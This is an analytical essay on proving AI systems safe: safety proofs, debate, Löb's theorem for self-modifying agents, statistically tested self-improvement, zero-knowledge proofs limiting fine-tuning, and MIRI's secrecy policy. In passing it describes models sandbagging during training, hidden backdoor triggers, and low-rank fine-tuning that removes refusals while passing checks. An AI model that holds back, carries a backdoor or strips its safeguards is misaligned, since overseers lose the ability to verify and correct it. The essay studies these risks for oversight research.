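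Researchers already want world models for that purpose. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) lists planning, control and learning from imagined experience among their uses. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that a computer can formally verify, and describes efficient planning and self-improving agents as expected benefits, alongside safety guarantees.

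Dalrymple and others point out that the world model doesn't have to be complete and can deliberately overestimate the range of what might happen. The limit "the pressure rises by at most 2 units a second" is enough for the proof, but it is a poor forecast. A collection of such limits would help a planner much less than accurate predictions would. But loose limits make safety harder to prove. If the model had allowed a rise of 5 units a second, the proof would have failed, however well the controller behaved on the real tank.

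So a world model for one narrow task is probably safe to publish, while one for a general-purpose system could well help others build more capable systems. But if that model were kept secret, readers couldn't judge whether it was right. An accuracy score wouldn't replace inspection, since Yu notes that accurate predictions don't establish safety on their own. A system can also make errors when it observes its surroundings, evaluates its plans or carries them out.

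### Where the British programme stands

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, the programme that helped pay for Berrang and colleagues' work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning needed to use these tools.

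In November 2025 the agency cancelled the second phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Leading AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities he needed to arrive without a dedicated team.

Nora Ammann has since taken over, and ARIA has put the effort into a more ambitious Technical Area 1, whose first applications will likely be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also took proposals for a small number of further projects until 31 October 2026.

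The change of direction is relevant to the most common objection to guaranteed safe AI, that nobody can write down a good enough model of the world or a formula for "harm". The usual reply is to start with narrow tasks. Software and chips are especially suitable because engineers already have exact descriptions of them. But a proof that a program is secure doesn't cover what else the AI that wrote the program might do, so the programme's first results probably won't answer the objection for general-purpose systems.

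Secrecy is easier when a proof covers only an AI system's output. If the system writes a program and a proof that the program is correct, a reader can check both without knowing anything about the system, as with OpenAI's Lean proofs.

### Showing that a secret system qualifies

None of these theorems describes a particular AI system, so publishing them gives no system's design away. The trouble starts when a developer says that its own system meets the assumptions, because outsiders then need evidence about that system:

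| Assumption | Evidence | Would the evidence reveal secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the exponent that links g and h | The public phrase behind h | No |
| The controller opens the valve far enough | A zero-knowledge proof about two hidden numbers | Only the form of the rule |
| People judge the smallest questions correctly | Experiments with human judges | No |
| The developer trained the model by debate | Records of the training | Yes, unless a zero-knowledge proof can replace them |
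| The model didn't hold back during training | Measurements inside the model and extra training runs | Probably |
| The model's arguments aren't too sensitive | Transcripts of its debates | Yes, if they discuss the developer's own research |

A zero-knowledge proof of training would help with the fourth row, but the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which debate uses to train a model. The fifth row is harder because nobody has settled what to measure. A developer could let an auditor inspect the model, perhaps in an enclave, but the public would then have to rely on the auditor's judgement for the assumption most in doubt.

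The last row is awkward for the case Buhl and colleagues chose. Their model does AI research for its developer, so its debates would be about how to build better AI systems. The transcripts that would show outsiders how well the oversight worked would also contain the knowledge a cautious developer most wants to withhold.

A developer can avoid much of this by checking the system's answers instead of the system. Li and colleagues' guarantee against false claims holds whatever Alice does, just as Pedersen's reduction covers every cheat, so outsiders don't need to know how the developer trained Alice, or even whether she is a neural network. They do need to trust the judges and whoever makes Bob's random choices, and an independent body could supply both.

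This takes thousands of human judgements for a single answer, and someone has to put the question in yes-or-no form. A model that acts on its own makes far too many decisions for people to judge each one this way. Buhl and colleagues would also put its actions to debate, but with a second model that imitates human judges, so outsiders would have to trust the imitation too.

### An oversight method can also improve models

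AI companies can train a model most easily on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or code that has to pass tests. Li and colleagues call the ability to design such training one of the core drivers of recent progress. Debate would extend this training to tasks that no program can mark, such as social science research. A company that used debate to keep its model honest about social science would also make the model better at it.

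Something like this has already happened in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system. During its training, one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism, which they describe as debate-like. They don't claim that its developers took the idea from the debate papers, and anyone familiar with peer review could have thought of it. The example is therefore better evidence that oversight methods can raise capability than that publishing the theorems raised it.

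Irving and colleagues wanted debate to produce models about as strong as those trained without safety measures, because developers might otherwise choose the unsafe methods. The gain in capability is therefore intended, and it does no harm if the safety comes with it. But a careless developer could copy the model that finds mistakes and leave out the sensitivity limit, the checks for exploration hacking and the restrictions on use, all of which take time and money. Pedersen's reduction can't be misused this way, because knowing that a cheat could find discrete logarithms doesn't help anyone find them.

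## Theorems on safe self-modification, and proofs about model updates

A safety proof covers only the version of a system it was written for. Outsiders need a new proof if the developer retrains the system, or if the system modifies itself by changing its own code or weights or building its successor. Logicians have asked whether such a system could prove that its successor is safe. More recently, cryptographers have tried to prove to outsiders that a secret model changed only a little.

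### A program that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. According to Schmidhuber's history of AI, *2006* (2007), the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. It also starts with a utility function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes, and a proof searcher, which goes through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that running the paired program would raise expected utility.

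The proof has to show that switching to the new code now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, so it can't get stuck on a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

This is true only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the valve controller were a Gödel machine and its axioms wrongly stated that the gauge never jams, it could prove that a dangerous rewrite was useful. It could also miss good rewrites, because Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Schmidhuber answers that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find a useful one either. That seems doubtful, since programmers often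 improve software without proving that they have.

Anyone can publish the optimality theorem without revealing a design, because it doesn't specify an architecture. But the proofs found by a working Gödel machine would start from axioms describing its own hardware and code, so publishing one could reveal the machine's design.

### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an obstacle to this kind of self-improvement. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and a "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

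Let T be a consistent formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs in T are strings of symbols, which can be represented as numbers, so T's language can express statements about T's own proofs. The formula □P means "T has a proof of P". By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only when it also proves P. T therefore does not prove □P → P for every statement P, even though it seems obvious that if T proves P, then P is true.

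To see why, assume that T proves □P → P. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves S. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so T can also prove that it proves S.
2. Together, S and "T proves S" give P, so T proves P.
3. T can carry out the first two steps itself. It therefore proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
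4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to the previous line gives "if T proves S, then P". That is S itself, so T proves S.
5. By the first two steps, T proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". If T proved that it would never prove P, it would also prove P, which would make it useless.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Suppose the valve controller, A₁, issues a command only after proving in T that the command is safe for the tank in the long run. It could hand over to A₂, a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. To approve the handover, A₁ would have to prove that A₂ is safe, and the natural proof has three steps:

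1. A₂ issues a command c only if T proves that c is safe.
2. If T proves that c is safe, then c is safe.
3. Therefore every command that A₂ issues is safe.

A₁ can establish the first step by reading A₂'s code. The second step has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only for commands that T already proves safe. If opening the valve fully would wreck the tank, and T proves only true statements, then T can't prove that this command is safe, so it can't prove the second step for it either. One such command is enough to block the argument, so A₁ has to reject A₂, even though A₁ relies on proofs in T for every command of its own.

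The obstacle arises when A₁'s only reason to trust A₂'s next command is that A₂ will have a proof. It doesn't arise if A₂ is a simple formula, because A₁ could then prove a limit on its commands directly, as the two-line certificate does. If the goal were only to keep the opening at or below 80 per cent, A₂ could end with an instruction that cuts any higher command to 80, and A₁ could check that instruction.

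A successor more capable than its maker is likely to be in that position. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them and had good reason to believe it was trying to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact choices the reasoner can't predict. In the theory of tiling agents, as *Vingean reflection* puts it, an agent may speak of its successor's actions only "inside of quantifiers". It can prove something about every action the successor might take, but can't go through the actions one at a time.

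The obvious remedy is to give A₁ a stronger theory than A₂. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₄. After five handovers, the current agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor by this argument. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this. Each agent also has to reason in a weaker theory than the one before, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

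### Ways round the obstacle, and their costs

Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, look for a way for an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even when those versions are far more intelligent. Their design splits the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that the action is good enough, and the verifier carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Because bad suggestions fail this check, nobody needs to understand the suggester, and the agent can replace it without proving anything about the new one. But if the agent replaces the verifier, it has to justify the new verifier, and Löb's theorem applies again. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, Fallenstein and Soares then rely on a descending chain of theories, each able to prove the next one consistent.

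A designer might try to make the chain endless, so that no theory is weaker than the one before. In 2013, Yudkowsky described a way this can fail, which he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only if it has a proof that somebody presses the button. Today's agent trusts that proof and leaves the button alone. Tomorrow's agent does the same, and nobody ever presses the button.

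Another approach keeps the same theory throughout but fixes the order in which agents look for proofs. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode, and sensible agents would continue forever. The agents can sometimes use Löb's theorem as a shortcut to trust, but whether they succeed depends on which options they consider first.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in 2016, uses probabilities instead of certainty. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. If the probabilities were market prices, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This property leads to a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the inductor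 learns that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives the statement at least about 90 per cent now. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem because the inductor never treats its later self as certain to be right.

However, the guarantees hold only in the long run. The theory gives no useful limit on how long the inductor might keep making mistakes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The inductor also produces only beliefs, so a designer would still have to work out how an agent should act on them.

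A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Abram Demski's research on tiling agents, suggests a more modest goal, in which researchers assume a "fixed meta level" that the system never modifies and let everything beneath it become very powerful. This avoids the obstacle but excludes systems that redesign themselves completely. *the loebian obstacle and why you should care*, written a decade after the original paper, argues that the problem still matters.

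### What the theorems disclose

MIRI published these papers before it decided to withhold most of its research. They contain almost no detail that would help anyone build a more capable AI system. The agents in them are idealised programs that search for proofs, so a rival would learn nothing from the papers about how to train a large model.

The theorems on safe self-modification guarantee nothing about a trained neural network. A network has no list of axioms, so nobody can look up which theory it reasons in or confirm that it acts only on valid proofs.

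A developer could still use a network as the suggester and an ordinary proof checker as the verifier. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes something similar for programs that inspect and modify themselves. Every modification would have to carry a proof, much as outside code does in Necula and Lee's system. Amin argues that the idea is worth revisiting now that program verification and language models have improved. This approach could protect properties that engineers can define for a program, such as which files it may open, but not properties that nobody can yet define, such as honesty.

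### Tests in place of proofs

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* noted in 2013 that Schmidhuber's machine "remains to be implemented", and proposed judging each change by its observed effect on performance rather than by proof. Self-improving systems built on language models have since used the same approach.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own code. The system tests the results and keeps an archive of agents, from which it chooses the parents of the next generation. The agent can't edit the code that maintains the archive and chooses the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

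A good test score may be due to luck, and it measures only the skill the test covers. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score on coding tests doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. A system that always builds on its top scorer may therefore neglect agents that would have had better descendants.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with the problem of luck. Their method compares the new version with the current one on fresh test examples, and adopts it only if the result would be sufficiently unlikely for a version that was no better. Such a test can still make a mistake, and the chance of at least one mistake grows as the system tries more updates. Wu and colleagues therefore set a budget for the whole process. If the budget is δ, attempt number k may have at most this chance of wrongly accepting:

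δ/(k(k + 1)).

With a budget of 5 per cent, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.83 and the tenth about 0.045. These chances never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many attempts there are. So if every test is valid, the chance that the system ever adopts a version no better than the one it replaces is at most 5 per cent.

Like the chain of theories, the budget is gradually used up. In one calculation with up to 512 observations per attempt, a modest real improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing at the 5 per cent level, but a less than 5 per cent chance at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. A developer could avoid this by collecting more evidence for later attempts, but the amount needed would keep rising.

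Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program for calculating integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. A rule that adopted any change that did better in eight comparisons adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs. The statistical method adopted none, but used almost nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a fixed 5 per cent level also let none through and used slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical method, so the result supports careful testing more than it supports the shrinking budget.

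They also ran it on an image classifier, for only two attempted updates. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, only the first new version was right 3,941 times and only the old one was right 954 times, so the system adopted the new version. The second had looked slightly better in development, but in this comparison only it was right 401 times and only the current version was right 405 times, so the system kept the current version. Wu and colleagues now treat their longer training runs as exploratory, because the surviving evidence doesn't show that the adopted updates passed a valid test.

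*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a looser standard to accept more good updates. It limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. The agents edit their own instructions, memory and tools, but not the underlying language model. When they kept every edit that scored higher on a sample of tasks, an average of 45.59 per cent of the accepted edits were not improvements. With the paper's statistical test, the share was 2.78 per cent.

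Gao and colleagues define a bad update as one that lowers performance by at least a chosen tolerance. Their guarantee therefore allows smaller losses, which could add up over many updates. Wu and colleagues note that researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

Tests suit secret systems better than a Gödel machine's proofs do, because a tester needs only the system's answers. A developer could commit cryptographically to the old and new versions of a system, then use South and colleagues' method to prove in zero knowledge that the new version did better on a chosen measure. The proof would cover only that measure.

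The statistical method also requires a part that never changes. Wu and colleagues assume the system can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, and changing any of these requires a separate argument. Their method avoids Löb's theorem because the system doesn't have to justify its own verifier, but people then have to trust the verifier.

### Proving how far a secret model has moved

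A developer that keeps both versions of a model secret may still want to prove that an update stayed within agreed limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually to adapt it to a task. Someone who controls this training could plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour or remove the model's refusals.

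The method starts with a base model that everyone trusts and a commitment to its weights, W₀. After fine-tuning, the developer commits to the new weights, W*, and proves that the difference, Δ = W* − W₀, meets a policy that the checker has chosen. The policy sets one of three limits for each block, which is a grid of weights such as one layer's:

| Limit | What it restricts | Proof size | Time to prove |
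|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | The overall size of the change: square the change to every weight, add the squares and take the square root | 67 KB | 19 s |
| Rank (here 8) | The pattern of the change | 2.2 KB | 29 s |
| Sparsity (here 100) | The number of weights that change | 15 KB | 49 s |

The times are for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Larger blocks take longer to prove, but the proofs stay the same size.

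A change to a grid of weights has rank 1 if we can assign a number to each row and each column so that every weight changes by its row's number times its column's number. Adding eight rank-1 changes together gives a change of rank at most 8. For a grid of 768 by 768 weights, such a change takes only 12,288 numbers to describe, although it can alter all 589,824 weights. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs few computing resources, produces low-rank changes.

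To prove a rank limit, the developer turns each grid into a polynomial in x and y. A change of rank 8 is then a sum of eight products, each multiplying a polynomial in x by a polynomial in y. The developer commits to all these polynomials, the checker picks x and y at random, and the developer reveals the polynomials' values at that point. If the rank were higher, the value for the change would almost certainly differ from the sum of the products. The revealed values depend on the secret weights, so someone who guessed the weights could use them to confirm the guess. A proof that met the strict definition of zero knowledge would have to hide these values too.

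To prove that an update is sparse, the developer commits to a list of the changed weights and the change to each. A calculation with random multipliers then shows that the list accounts for the whole difference between the models.

To prove a limit on the norm of the weight changes, the developer gives each change a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. The typical size of this sum equals the norm. The developer repeats this with 40 sets of signs and proves in zero knowledge that every sum is below a threshold.

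### A flaw in the norm proof

Shang and colleagues set the threshold too high for the theorem they claim. With 40 sums and their chosen error rate of 0.5 per cent, their formula puts it at 4.4 times the permitted norm. By the theorem, an update above about 1.35 times the permitted norm should almost always fail. But if a dishonest developer changes only one weight, every sum equals that change with a plus or minus sign, so a change of up to 4.4 times the permitted norm always passes. The proof mistakenly uses a formula that limits the chance of a large sum to limit the chance of a small one.

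The theorem still fails when the change is spread over many weights. If an update has 1.5 times the permitted norm, each sum would exceed the threshold only about once in 300 tries, so the update should pass all 40 checks about 87 per cent of the time. Shang and colleagues report that their prototype rejected 498 of 500 such updates. Either the prototype used a different rule from the one in the paper or the reported figure is wrong.

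The idea looks fixable. The average of the squared sums estimates the squared norm, and using more sums makes the estimate more accurate. A developer could also calculate the norm exactly inside a general-purpose proof, which Shang and colleagues estimate would take about 11 hours for one large block. The mistake doesn't affect the rank and sparsity proofs.

They also tested all three proofs together on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. Proving took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking took 10.5 milliseconds. The combined proof was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full difference. When they lowered the limit from rank 8 to rank 4, the attention layers correctly failed.

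These times come from a prototype that simulates part of the cryptography. The checker is also supposed to regenerate 40 random signs for every weight, which is about 670 million signs for a 4,096 by 4,096 block. That is hard to reconcile with the reported checking time of 0.39 milliseconds. A finished system would probably be slower.

The proofs hide the learned weights better than they hide the design. The policy sets a limit for each block, which shows how the developer has divided the model, and the checker needs the blocks' dimensions. A policy of "rank 8 in the attention layers" also suggests that the developer applies LoRA to those layers.

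### A small change that breaks the valve

Shang and colleagues state that their method limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves. The valve controller shows that a small change in the weights can still lead to unsafe behaviour. It sets each new opening to half the old one plus four times the pressure. Suppose an update changes only the first weight, from 0.5 to 0.55, so the change has a norm of 0.05. If the pressure stays at 10, the openings become 40, 62, about 74 and about 81 per cent, so the valve exceeds its limit in four seconds. The opening eventually approaches 89 per cent.

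Mathematicians can sometimes convert a limit on the change in a model's weights into a limit on the change in its outputs. To do this, they need a constant L such that an update of norm ε changes any output by at most Lε. For one step of the valve, with the pressure fixed and the old opening at most 80, changing the first weight by 0.05 moves the new opening by at most 4 points. But the controller uses each opening to calculate the next, so over time the 4 points grow to nearly 9. A language model also feeds each token back in as input, and a single different token can lead to a completely different answer. For a large network, L may be too big for the limit to be useful.

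Rank and sparsity limits don't restrict the size of a change. A rank-1 update can make the affected weights as large as the number format allows. A rank-8 LoRA update that trained away a model's refusals would comply with a rank-8 policy.

Large weight changes can also be harmless. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's outputs. A strict norm limit might reject that update but accept the one that breaks the valve.

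### What a chain of update proofs establishes

A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to every version of a secret model and prove that each version differs from the last only within set limits. Outsiders would then know that the developer had not substituted an unrelated model. If an accident occurred, an inspector could open the commitments and find the update that caused it.

The limits become weaker with every link. Ten updates of norm at most ε can produce a total change of norm 10ε. Ranks add up too. The attention grids in GPT-2 have 768 rows and columns, and any change to such a grid is a sum of 96 changes of rank at most 8. After 96 valid updates, the developer could have replaced all of these grids with anything. The developer can prevent this by also proving that each new version is close to the original, using the first commitment instead of the latest.

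The chain extends a safety guarantee to later versions only if the original proof left a margin. Suppose the valve's first weight had been 0.45. The second line of its certificate would then give 0.45 × 80 + 4 × 10 = 76, four points below the limit. An update of norm at most 0.049 can't raise that total by as much as 4, so a correct norm proof would show that the new valve also stays at or below 80 per cent, without a new safety proof. The flawed check could accept a change to one weight that is 4.4 times too large, so the margin would have to be correspondingly larger.

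For a controller this small, the developer would do better to prove the limit again for the new weights. The update proof would be more useful for a system whose safety was hard to prove, but such systems are usually large networks, and nobody knows how much a given change to a large network reduces the safety margin.

The method also requires both versions' weights to have the same shape, because it subtracts one set from the other. A developer can't use it after adding layers, adopting a new architecture or training the next model from scratch, which are the changes most likely to produce a much more capable successor.

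## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision to withhold its research

MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, openly published its work on tiling agents and logical induction. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step would at least generate data on what happens when a research group does this.

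Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the institute's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in *2018 Update*, a post he put together with colleagues. A new result would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the errors. MIRI's researchers hoped to find an alternative that people could understand and aim at a chosen goal from the start. They tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares revealed little else about the programme.

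### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

Soares described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", or finding concepts clear enough to think with. His example was infinity, which had hopelessly confused him at ten, as it had the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI wanted to clarify ideas such as "aiming" an AI system at a goal in the same way.

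Its researchers couldn't tell in advance whether such concepts would help only with safety. Soares illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics.

One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If the pressure in the valve example is between 7.9 and 8.1, four times the pressure is between 31.6 and 32.4. People use it to find how large an error could be, and it doesn't make any calculation faster. Whoever discovers it can publish it without helping anyone build a more capable system.

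The other was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, although it can't recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who published it helped make image classifiers possible centuries later.

Soares wanted to spread MIRI's insights as widely as possible if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but he wasn't sure that publishing them would do any good if they turned out like probability theory. Finding out which could take years, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. He added that the worry would matter less if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, because new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close those methods were, and he didn't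 want a policy that was safe only if they were very close.

He also thought secrecy helped researchers think. Those who expected to publish tended to avoid an idea until they had worked out what it might lead to, which took a lot of effort. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, participants said they thought more freely. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and judge its dangers only if they wanted to release it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, and a retreat differs from ordinary work in other ways.

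Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists never needed to read those hundreds of pages, because they could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. But the comparison also supports publishing unfinished work, since by Soares's own account Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes inside his laboratory, Maxwell would have had to work there to read them.

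### Lost critics, lost recruits and one exception

Soares listed the policy's main drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. Safety researchers elsewhere would miss out on useful insights, and keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships. He planned to make up some of the loss in recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

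Readers discussed the post on LessWrong, a forum that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had started. One was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI system does, and expected to be frustrated if it duplicated work that MIRI already had. Another pointed out that MIRI's future recruits were probably students who would spend years reading its papers before they applied, and suggested posting even rough notes once they were clearly safe. A reader who thought the policy sensible for MIRI's own research conceded that it was a very bad way to build a field. Isolation also has an advantage, because several teams working separately are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw, but this helps only if they eventually compare their work.

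The loss of criticism was probably the most serious harm. Outsiders could correct the main theorem about prover-estimator debate because its proof was public. In the 2018 post, Soares mentioned in passing that he had found a solution to the original tiling agents problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI's published ways around Löb's theorem all had drawbacks, such as needing a chain of ever weaker theories, but readers of the post couldn't find out what drawbacks his solution had.

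MIRI made exceptions to its policy of withholding research. When Evan Hubinger joined from an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. He wanted to work with both safety researchers and the wider machine-learning community, and said he would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk. A comment under his announcement described the policy as a way to protect researchers from pressure to publish too early. On that view, researchers didn't need to withhold a project if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public.

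MIRI continued to publish some of its research, but outsiders couldn't judge the hidden research from the published part, because MIRI didn't choose that part to be typical. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

### A failure that nobody outside could examine

In the same post, Soares announced that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. Some of the staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the research. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the result more mildly, as less concrete progress than expected.

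MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it turned to politics. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One staff member argued in a footnote that MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run. By the end of 2024, MIRI was hiring communications specialists and technical governance researchers, and preparing a book.

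These events provide little of the data Clark had hoped for. The programme was secret and it failed, but most attempts to build a new foundation for a field fail, including open ones. MIRI's published theories hadn't solved the problem either. Soares didn't name secrecy among the possible causes, but this is only weak evidence that it was harmless, since people who never received outside criticism can't easily judge what it would have caught.

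Secrecy made the failure less useful. Other researchers can normally learn from a failed project that an approach is a dead end, or spot the mistake in it. According to *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment as a Field*, nobody really knows, for some research areas, what MIRI tried, what worked, or how it turned out that way. Another group could spend years on the same approach without knowing that MIRI had already tried it.

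When MIRI announced the failure, most of the work was still undisclosed, and there is no public sign that a rival has obtained it. Outsiders can't tell whether it contained anything worth protecting. Soares had written in 2018 that the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon, so the immediate danger was probably small. But the failure doesn't prove that the notes are safe to publish, because an optimisation method that nobody can reliably direct might still be powerful.

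### What spills over from safety into capability

MIRI had to decide whether to publish research that might advance both safety and capability. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between openness about science, code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer can choose a different degree of openness for each.

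He worries mainly that sharing science and code narrows the gap between rivals. A developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe could take that time if it had a year's lead, but with a month's lead it would fall behind a rival that skipped the work. A safety measure that made the system a hundred times slower would be just as hard to adopt in a close race.

Bostrom judges openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, at least if it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. He suggests that safety work may benefit especially from outsiders, because developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about what it can do, where they get more objective feedback. This is an argument against MIRI's policy, since the institute had few ways to test its safety research. Bostrom allows that an unusually altruistic and careful group might lose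 by letting in less careful people.

Whether Bostrom's condition holds depends on the kind of knowledge. Pedersen's reduction meets it, while debate clearly also contributes to capability. Nobody could yet say whether MIRI's basic theory met it. Shevlane and Dafoe's test, which compares how much publication helps attackers and defenders, doesn't settle such a case because both quantities are unknown, so the researchers have to choose a default.

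MIRI chose to withhold. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) argues for the opposite. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. The essay would let researchers call an idea one only if they had strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
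- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know it.
- It has no implications for safety.

The essay argues that people overrate ideas they never test. It describes researchers who claimed dangerous discoveries that had already been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea gains status, and nobody can refute the claim without seeing the idea. Managers can also use secrecy to avoid explaining their decisions. These are one person's recollections, though the incentives are plausible.

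The four conditions also have problems. One requires showing that an idea works at scale, but somebody has to build it to show this, and more people then learn about it. Probability theory would have failed that condition for centuries. Taken literally, the fourth condition would allow someone to publish a method that made training a hundred times faster as long as it also had some use in safety. Yet the essay itself says that people should generally not share a discovery that large.

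### Easy to make secret, hard to release

*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), by the AI safety start-up Conjecture, describes in detail how a company might handle such decisions. It sorts projects into three levels. Only named people may know about a secret project, only certain groups about a private one, and anyone about a public one. Employees may not reveal a technique that trains networks faster. If such a technique is already in the literature, they may not reveal the company's interest in it, because this would draw attention to it. Gidney later made a similar point about Google's circuits.

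Conjecture keeps secrets even from most of its own staff, because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. In its example, if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent. The calculation assumes that whether one person leaks doesn't affect whether the others do.

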